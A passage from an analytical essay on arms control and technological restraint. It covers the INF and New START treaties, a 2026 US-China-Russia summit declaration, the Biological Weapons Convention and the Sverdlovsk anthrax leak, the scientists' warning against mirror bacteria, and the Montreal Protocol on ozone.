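The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify it, because many of these missiles travelled on trucks and one Soviet type resembled a longer-range missile that remained legal. Inspectors therefore visited bases, watched crews destroy the missiles and kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory in each country.

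A total ban made the inspectors' work easier. If a treaty allows 500 missiles, an inspector who finds one has to know where the other 499 are. Under a ban, finding a single missile proves a violation once the deadline for destroying them has passed. The consultants of 1946 had wanted the same advantage when they proposed outlawing every unauthorised uranium mine.

Moscow accepted foreign inspectors under the INF Treaty of 1987, after refusing them in 1963, because Gorbachev feared them less than Khrushchev had and wanted the agreement more. The change did not depend on any new device. The two countries then made large cuts in their long-range weapons under the START I treaty of 1991. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

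### New START and its expiry

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, gives its three limits for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not

The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which solved the problem that SALT I could not. The count was still imperfect, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. The treaty did not limit shorter-range nuclear weapons or missile defences.

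Both countries said they had met the limits by 2018. Russia complained that the United States had met them only by excluding 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers that it classed as converted. As in the 1970s quarrel over Soviet silos, both sides knew the equipment existed but disagreed about its purpose.

Inspections and data exchanges ended before the limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the limits. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)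 reports that both governments said they were still observing them.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump did not take up the offer. American officials wanted a treaty that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman said that any extension would have to be formal (WTOP News, *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks*, 2026). By December there were still no negotiations, according to Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association (*A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

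### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen for the three countries' first joint summit. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) printed the full text of their joint declaration. Only one of its four points is about nuclear weapons, and it is two sentences long. It repeats an older formula, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump, Xi and Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

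The declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin set no limits on weapons and no date for the dialogue to begin, and it did not provide for inspections. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and would force nobody to comply. Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed the declaration's sentence about nuclear war in 1985. China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and added the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

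There were two small signs of progress. China has long refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition in his statement before the meeting. He also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The 1963 hotline suggests that crisis communication may be the easiest place to start.

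The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests another modest step, an agreement to give notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, and China voluntarily gave notice of its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis has noted that China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loads every launcher it has. All three countries could therefore promise to respect that limit without giving up much, though the promise might not last without a way to check it.

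### Why three parties are harder to balance than two

The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, or more than 5,000 counting retired ones. China has more than 600. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said China had in the low 200s in 2020, and American officials expect it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

Two countries of similar strength can agree on equal limits. With arsenals of 4,000, 4,000 and 600, every simple formula gives somebody a reason to refuse:

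- An equal limit of 4,000 would allow China to build more than six times what it has.
- An equal limit of 600 would require the United States and Russia to give up 85% of their warheads.
- A freeze at present levels would make China's inferiority permanent.

Trump said in an interview that it was very hard for a country with 4,000 weapons to offer to give up half, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (2026).

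Two rivals can each have as many warheads as the other, but the United States and Russia cannot both meet their aims if Russia wants to match the United States and the United States wants to match Russia and China combined. The United States would need 4,600 warheads. Russia would then have to add 600 to stay level, which would raise the American target to 5,200. The build-up would continue as long as China had any warheads and the other two kept to their aims. In April 2025 the American government did not rule out a build-up to face Russia and China at once, according to Kommersant's *Трамп выступил за переговоры России, Китая и США по вооружениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper report.

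Deterrence does not require matching totals, since a country needs only enough surviving weapons to retaliate. "You only need about ten," Trump said before the summit. The spiral would stop if governments planned on that basis, but missile defence threatens smaller arsenals more. If one warhead in ten survives a first strike, as in the earlier example, China would have about 60 left and Russia about 400. An American defence that could stop 100 warheads could therefore block all of China's retaliation but only a quarter of Russia's. Even a defence small enough for Russia to tolerate could drive a Chinese build-up.

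The parties also disagree about who should take part. Russia wants limits on Britain and France, which have smaller arsenals and have resisted joining such talks. China has no history of exchanging data or inspectors with Washington. In February 2026 an American official accused China of concealing nuclear test explosions and preparations for tests with a force of hundreds of tons of TNT, which China denied. The problem of small underground explosions had also prevented a full test ban in 1963.

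### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

A sceptic could argue that these treaties recorded what the parties would have done anyway. SALT I froze launchers at existing levels and did not limit MIRVs. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), apparently from the office of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, anticipated the complaint that the ABM Treaty left the country with a defence of Washington "that no one wants". New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers also constrained Russia little. In 2018 Russia reported having only 527, although its 1,444 warheads were much closer to the warhead limit.

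The test ban partly fits the sceptical view. Kimball and Boese report that Kennedy won his military chiefs' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Weapons development continued through underground tests for three decades. The treaty also weakened public pressure for a full ban, because people no longer saw mushroom clouds and worried less about fallout.

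But the three countries that signed in 1963 stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The comparison is imperfect because their weapons programmes were younger, and they may have refused because they needed the tests. Still, the informal pause of 1958 had collapsed within three years, while the treaty's ban on atmospheric tests held. The ban probably lasted because it let the signatories keep testing underground. It also spared the rest of the world most of the fallout.

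The INF Treaty is the clearest case of restraint, since both sides destroyed working missiles that they had deployed. But Gorbachev's wish for better relations helped to produce both the treaty and the cuts, so the treaty alone does not explain the cuts.

Recording what weapons each side has can also restrain both, because inspections provide some of the confidence in the other side that a stag hunt requires. Without inspections, planners tend to assume the worst and build accordingly. New START's expiry will test this. If both countries load spare warheads onto their existing missiles, that will suggest the treaty was restraining them. By the end of 2026, it was too early to tell.

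On this evidence, the treaties redirected the competition more than they reduced it. They banned atmospheric tests, nationwide missile defences for thirty years, and intermediate-range missiles for about as long. The two countries often shifted their effort to whatever remained legal.

### The five measures, 1972 and 2026

| | The agreements of 1972 | A three-way limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that must hold back | Two | Three, or five with Britain and France |
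| Gain from cheating | Small for a few extra missiles, larger for a secret missile defence | Still small for a few extra warheads, but larger if the limits are low |
| Visibility of cheating | Good for silos and radars, poor for warheads | Good for silos, poor for warheads without inspectors |
| Time to react | Years, because silos and radars are slow to build | Less, because a country can add warheads to existing missiles |
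| Compensation | Similar concessions to exchange | China gives up growth, or the other two give up most of their warheads |

Four of the five look worse in 2026, and the fifth, the gain from cheating, depends on how low the limits are. Technology explains only part of the change. MIRVs shortened the time to react, because a country with spare room on its missiles can add warheads without building a silo. Satellites made weapons easier to see, which made the agreements of 1972 possible. By 2010 inspectors could count the warheads that satellites missed, but they lost that ability after 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The three-party problem comes from China's decision to build a much larger arsenal of nuclear weapons, which it has had since 1964.

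## Dangerous biology: a weapons ban without inspections, and mirror bacteria

Governments could count missile silos by satellite, and inspectors could later count warheads. Biological weapons leave much less to count, because a state can make them in ordinary-looking buildings. In 1972 governments agreed to ban them anyway, without inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on a vast scale. In 2024 a group of biologists tried to prevent a different danger, a kind of bacterium that nobody yet knew how to build. Their request that nobody build it has fared better so far, partly because nobody has yet been able to.

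### What the convention of 1972 bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but let countries keep them. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defence (*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*). The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its 189 members (The Washington Times, 2025) promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons.

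The ban depends on purpose. A country may grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine but not to put in a bomb. The convention does not list forbidden germs or set maximum quantities. It allows a germ only if peaceful or protective work justifies the type and amount.

The treaty left out inspections for several reasons. In the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union had offered to accept only a few inspections a year, and by the end it would not accept even one. Britain, which proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, doubted that any inspection system could work for them and preferred a ban without one to no ban. The United States had already given up its biological weapons on its own. American officials thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones, so they worried less about what a cheat would gain. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain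 to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government judged the value of these weapons differently, and soon after signing it expanded its programme. Much of the work was done through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Estimates of the programme's size rely heavily on former insiders. Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, estimated that the programme had about 60,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s. Outsiders have never had the records to check that figure.

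The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, according to an estimate cited in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Vaccine research could not explain that capacity. American scientists and officials first saw the plant in 1995, after Kazakhstan had become independent.

Alibek has said that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement. If their superiors didn't either, this was partly a security dilemma, in which the United States had stopped but could not prove it. Suspicion doesn't explain everything, though, because a government that only feared a secret American programme could have asked for inspections on both sides, and Moscow opposed them.

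### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. That October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident. American analysts went back to their satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city.

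Experts disagreed about the evidence for more than a decade. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of a ban on biological weapons, to review it, and he doubted that a leak was to blame. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases with 64 deaths, all of which they attributed to eating bad meat. Meselson found this explanation plausible, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

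He had reasons for caution. Anthrax was already common among animals in the region. The same intelligence agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, had found that accusation unsubstantiated.

The truth came out after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological weapons site. That May a newspaper quoted him as saying "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause".

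Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes and a government list of the dead, drawn up to compensate relatives. They worked out where 66 of the patients, including some survivors, had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Most had been in a strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away.

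Airport records showed that the wind had blown along that line for most of 2 April and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Nine patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the affected part of the city, but five of them had attended army reserve classes inside the strip that week. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) concluded in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the germs had escaped into the air from the military site, a reversal of Meselson's earlier view. Former members of the programme later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

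The death toll is still slightly uncertain. The government's list had 68 names. Meselson and colleagues removed three because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man, for a total of 66. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions witnesses who put the toll at about 105 and an article with a figure as high as a thousand. No records support those numbers, but the KGB removed the hospital files, so it is hard to rule out some missing victims.

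The accident did not end the programme. Yeltsin said that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, had asked for the production facilities to be scrapped, but that the laboratories had moved to another region. Anthrax production moved to Stepnogorsk, and foreign accusers in the 1980s had no way to trace it there.

### Why peaceful and military laboratories look alike

Even after Meselson's team had traced the outbreak to Compound 19, they could not say whether the work there had broken the convention. They estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, which a laboratory doing legal defensive research could have lost. American weapons specialists thought the release must have involved pounds, which would point to production. Insiders provided evidence that could not have come from the map alone. Alibek said the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and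 together with Yeltsin's admission this makes it very hard to believe that the work was legal.

Weapons parts can have a defensive explanation too. In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, admitted that a workshop at Sverdlovsk had made copies of American germ bombs. He said the army needed the copies to learn how to respond to an attack.

An invented example shows how this affects inspections. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 laboratories and factories, ten of which secretly work on weapons. They come to suspect nine of the ten. They also suspect one in ten of the honest sites, because some have defence or commercial secrets and won't give inspectors full access. That makes 108 suspected sites, of which 99 are innocent. Any government the inspectors accuse can plausibly say that its site is one of the 99.

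### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

In the 1990s the convention's members began negotiating a protocol for checking compliance. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to them, and allowed any member to request an investigation of a suspicious site. In July 2001 the United States said it could not accept the draft, even if revised. American officials argued that the visits would catch few cheats while exposing the country's biodefence work and its drug companies' trade secrets.

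One refusal was enough to stop the negotiations because they worked by consensus. According to Richard Guthrie's meeting report *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025), several delegations wanted to carry on and could have done so under another rule. It is doubtful that a protocol would have been worth much without the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

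The invented example above supports the American objection, because inspectors who raise many false alarms will struggle to prove anything. Sverdlovsk better supports the case for inspections. Good scientists relying on satellite images and second-hand reports disagreed for 13 years about where the germs had come from, and two visits largely settled the question. But those visits took place after the Russian president had stopped defending the old story, and inspectors sent in 1980 would have found a much less helpful government. Even during the visits, Russia kept Western inspectors out of the military compound, according to PBS Frontline.

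The protocol might have done more by making cheating harder. A programme with tens of thousands of workers would have had to maintain a convincing cover story at every declared site through repeated visits. This would have been easier for small programmes.

### Where the talks stand in 2026

Verification stayed off the agenda for about two decades. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), lets it consider "possible legally-binding measures". The group also needs consensus, and it failed to finish its report in December 2025, when delegates had agreed on about half the text.

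By the end of the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Five working days remained, scheduled for 7 to 11 December. The percentage overstates how close the talks were to success. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and if the whole report fails, no country has to stand by the parts it accepted, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). On the first day of the August session, delegations objected to several paragraphs they had already approved in private.

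Trade is one of the hardest subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between countries that want easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful use and countries that want to keep the right to refuse exports. Access is much of what the first group gets in return for belonging to the convention. The second group fears that these exports could help someone build a weapon.

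Even complete success in December would not create an inspectorate, because inspections would need further agreements. The draft report would set up bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, and an open-ended working group to discuss verification. Judging by a UN transcript of the August session, this group would discuss prohibited activities, germs and toxins and their quantities, and equipment.

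The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's members to use the opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was more sceptical, given two decades of American opposition to verification. The American delegation gave the sceptics some support at the August session by questioning the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

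Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's security council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories worldwide. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reported that he produced no supporting documents. In 1980 Washington could not prove an accusation that was true. Medvedev's accusation looks much weaker, but the convention also gives an innocent country no accepted way to clear itself.

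The Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that the process could collapse if the members failed to agree. Some delegates were already wondering whether to work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. Guthrie also points out that biological weapons have spread less over the past half-century than many commentators feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. It probably deserves some, because a government that wants these weapons now has to hide them. But many governments may have agreed with Nixon's officials that the weapons weren't worth having.

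### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life almost always uses the same form of each. For instance, its proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks, and its DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. Chemists have made individual mirror molecules for decades, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

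*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 38 scientists published in *Science* that December, warned against ever making mirror bacteria. A 299-page technical report accompanied it. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape both. In the worst case it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

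The scientists asked that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safety features, unless strong evidence emerged that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. They also wanted funders to refuse such projects, according to the news agency UNIAN. They did not object to continued work on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

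Some of the signatories had spent years working towards mirror life, as two of them wrote in Think Global Health. This makes the warning more credible, since it went against their own research plans. The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. They thought a mirror bacterium might be possible in 10 to 30 years.

### Who has agreed to hold back, and who objects

Nobody has signed a treaty on mirror life. Some of the researchers who warned against it had hoped to build it, and they gave up that goal. Supporters of the warning then organised meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. In June 2026 the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall summed up the discussions as a consensus that the risks of mirror organisms "far outweigh any benefits". Wain-Hobson quotes their article at length in *More tedium to call out*.

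Official bodies have begun to act. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2026 that mirror cells could have catastrophic effects in some scenarios, according to kz24.news. The US government made the firmest decision on 28 July 2026, when it published a policy against high-risk biological research. A footnote lists the creation of mirror organisms among the work the policy forbids. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the footnote but thought parts of the text still needed defining. Because the policy is national, it cannot bind a foreign laboratory that takes no American money.

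In July 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed going further, with a strategy to stop anyone from creating mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises the reasoning. RAND argues that the United States should involve China and other scientific powers from the start, because an agreement only among allies might provoke the competition it was supposed to prevent. RAND also advises against secrecy, since the materials and skills already exist in many countries.

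Some of the disagreement is about how certain the danger is. No one has observed a mirror organism, so the argument that one would be dangerous rests on what biologists know about ordinary organisms. kz24.news reports that British science advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but might also make it worse at infecting normal cells. That makes it fair to doubt the worst predictions, but it is a poor reason to build the organism to test them.

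A second disagreement is about how early in the research to stop. A ban on finished organisms would still let scientists make everything short of one. RBC-Ukraine mentions proposals to restrict mirror ribosomes, reversed versions of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, because they would be a direct step towards a mirror cell. Stopping earlier gives more warning but blocks more useful research. RAND reports that some laboratories have said openly that they want to build a viable mirror cell, so the agreement among the scientists at the meetings does not cover everyone who might try.

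### The moratorium of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

Biologists had tried something similar fifty years earlier. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. Researchers generally complied, although no law required it.

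The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the experiments could resume with precautions suited to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen.

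Berg's colleagues could already do the experiments they were postponing, and they expected important discoveries from them. Within a few years, companies were using the methods to make medicines. A permanent ban would have been very hard to sustain. Asilomar offered the researchers a way to resume the experiments, which probably made the pause easier to accept.

The 2024 warning offered no such route for mirror organisms. It said that safety features could not be relied on to contain one, and that people probably could not learn from a small accident. RAND makes the same argument about rules that adapt to experience, since the first successful experiment might also be when containment becomes impossible. In 1975, by contrast, regulators could start with strict rules and relax them as evidence came in.

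The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was expanding its secret programme. Agreement among scientists who publish their work is weak evidence of how people who work in secret will behave.

### Why restraint came more easily

A technology is easiest to give up before anyone has it. Halting the Soviet programme in 1979 would have meant closing plants and dismissing staff. Nobody has to close anything to keep a promise not to build mirror bacteria, and most of the people who made that promise gave up only a distant research goal. Useful work on mirror molecules can continue. Niels Bohr had wanted talks about the atomic bomb to begin at the same stage, before anyone had built one.

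Cost also limits mirror life to a small number of possible builders. James Smith, who signed the 2024 paper and directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost of creating it at $500 million to $1 billion. Few institutions could raise that without a government or a very rich donor, so most attempts would stop if the main funders refused to pay. This barrier will weaken if biotechnology keeps getting cheaper.

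Who would be harmed matters even more. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so a government can hope to use it against an enemy without harming its own people. A mirror bacterium that behaved as the scientists fear would also threaten its makers. In the game from the first section, A raced because being the only one with the technology was worth 4, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. If A believes that a mirror bacterium would be a disaster for everyone, being the only one to have it is worth less than 1. A then prefers to hold back whatever B does, so it doesn't need inspections to check whether B is holding back too.

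That reasoning only restrains people who accept the warning. RAND expects that anyone who pursued mirror life would reject the scientific case, believe the risks were controllable, or imagine that mirror life could be aimed as a weapon. Promises from rivals would do little to change such a person's mind, but better evidence and open argument might. *Biological risk from the mirror world* makes the related point that the threat is avoidable only if people have common knowledge of it.

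The dispute over gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous or better at spreading, shows how much it matters whether research is already under way. Imperiale and Casadevall have long defended such research. In 2026 they concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms, after asking whether the organisms would address a serious threat, whether suitable experts had weighed the risks and benefits, and whether precautions could reduce the danger. Wain-Hobson thinks that some well-known gain-of-function experiments fail the same test. He may be too harsh, but those experiments already had laboratories, careers and grants behind them when the argument began, while mirror bacteria had very little.

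The restraint on mirror life is therefore weak evidence about harder cases. The warning has changed what scientists plan and what at least one government will allow, but no laboratory has yet been close to making a mirror bacterium and chosen to stop. Nobody will know for years whether the warning will still deter scientists once they can make one.

### The five measures for each case

| | Biological weapons | Mirror bacteria in 2026 |
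|---|---|---|
| Parties that must hold back | Every state able to run a programme, including the convention's 189 members | Few, because building one might cost $500 million or more |
| Gain from cheating | Small in Washington's view, large in Moscow's | Negative for anyone who accepts the warning, possibly large in the eyes of someone who doesn't |
| Visibility of cheating | Poor, because legal and illegal work use the same equipment | Good for published research, poor for a secret project |
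| Time to react | The Soviet programme ran for about two decades after the signing before Moscow admitted it | Probably a decade or more before the first organism, perhaps none afterwards |
| Compensation | Access to peaceful biology, which members still dispute | Little needed while work on mirror molecules stays legal |

The entries for mirror bacteria will change as the science advances. Cheaper methods would increase the number of laboratories that must hold back and shorten the decade of warning. Visibility is already poor, and governments have the most time to improve it before anyone can build the organism.

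## How states agreed to protect the ozone layer

Scientists warned against mirror bacteria before anyone could make them, but they warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) only after the chemicals had spread into refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam around the world. Governments still agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs, and every country eventually joined the agreement.

### From a hypothesis to a hole

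Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would damage this layer. CFCs are very stable, which made them safe to use indoors but also lets them drift upwards for years without breaking down. Strong ultraviolet light eventually splits them and releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom removes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process, destroying many thousands of ozone molecules.

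In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted such a large loss there. Chemists later worked out that clouds form in the extreme cold, and that the cloud particles help chlorine destroy ozone. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of strong winds keeps the cold air in place.

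The Antarctic ozone hole alarmed the public, but scientists still disputed its cause when diplomats met in Montreal in September 1987 and agreed to the first cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Research aircraft were flying over Antarctica that month, and their strongest evidence that chlorine was responsible became public two weeks after the signing.

### What governments agreed in Montreal

An earlier treaty, signed in Vienna in March 1985, committed countries to research and cooperation but not to cuts in CFCs. Each side in those talks had wanted a rule that matched what it already did. The United States, which had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, wanted others to ban them too. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its own factories room to increase production.

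Under the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries promised to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and to half from 1998. Developing countries that used very little could wait another ten years. The original wording of *Article 4*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, also required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty within a year of its taking effect, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A country outside the treaty could avoid these import bans by showing that it met the members' targets.

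The 1987 text was vague about money. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts that India was planning to make and use more CFCs and at first resisted joining. In 1990 the members set up a fund through which richer countries pay poorer countries' extra costs. They offered $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

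The 1990 meeting also replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 the members brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. They can vote to speed up the schedule for chemicals already on the list, and the vote binds every member without each parliament having to ratify the change. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts this procedure among the treaty's main innovations. The procedure let governments start with a cut they could accept and go further as they learned what substitutes would cost.

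### Why the United States would have acted alone

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost Americans $21 billion. It put their benefits at $3,575 billion if other countries took part and $1,373 billion if the United States made the cuts alone. By these estimates, even acting alone would have brought about $65 in benefits for each dollar spent.

Most of those benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer among Americans over more than a century. The total therefore depends heavily on how an economist values a life, especially one saved far in the future. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of fifty, they would still have exceeded the cost. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) also concludes that acting alone was worthwhile for the United States. An economic analysis inside the White House had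 also helped settle a dispute in President Reagan's government, where some officials opposed strong limits.

The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and it needed no inspectors or penalties to keep its promise. It still had a strong reason to recruit other states, because their cuts would add more than $2 trillion to its benefits.

### How trade limits could tip the rest

Other countries had less reason to act alone. A small country's CFCs do little damage to the ozone layer above it, so it might prefer to let others make the cuts. In *Negotiating the next climate change treaty*, the economist Scott Barrett (2009) examined how the protocol overcame this problem. His wider work is about self-enforcing treaties, under which no country gains by staying out or leaving, even though no higher authority can punish it.

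Suppose there are ten identical countries. Joining the treaty costs a country 3, because it must replace its CFCs, and its cuts are worth 1 to each of the ten, including itself. A country therefore loses 2 by joining, so none joins, although each would gain 7 if all ten did. Now suppose that each country gains 1 from trading with each of the others, and that the treaty forbids trade between members and outsiders.

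| Others that have joined | Joining, no trade limits | Staying out, no trade limits | Joining, with trade limits | Staying out, with trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

If six countries have joined the treaty, a seventh that joins gains 7 from all seven countries' cuts but loses 3 by making its own cuts and 3 in trade with the three countries still outside, which leaves it with 1. If it stays out, it gains 6 from the others' cuts and loses 6 in trade with them, which leaves it with nothing. It therefore joins, which makes joining even more attractive to the last three. If only five others had joined, it would stay out.

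Trade limits turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Once the threat of these limits has persuaded every country to join, no country loses any trade by keeping the threat in place.

The members of a treaty also have to be willing to carry out the threat to limit trade. Barrett argues that they would be, because otherwise CFC production could move to countries outside the treaty and undo some of the members' cuts. To address the risk of getting stuck below the tipping point, the negotiators agreed that the protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Countries that wanted to act anyway, such as the United States, helped to reach that threshold.

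The example exaggerates the penalty, since the real limits covered only CFCs and some products containing them. India and China also stayed out for several years after the trade limits were in the treaty, and joined only once the fund was on offer. Both had large home markets, so losing foreign trade in refrigerators would have hurt them less than a small exporter. The trade limits probably mattered most for smaller countries, and the fund for India and China.

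### The world without the treaty

In 2009 a NASA team led by Paul Newman simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by about 3% a year. The simulated planet had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By then, ultraviolet light in cities such as Washington was strong enough to burn fair skin in about five minutes. Another team, led by Paul Young, estimated in 2021 that such a world would also be about 2.5°C warmer by 2100. About 1.7°C of that would come from the CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and the rest from damaged plants absorbing less carbon dioxide.

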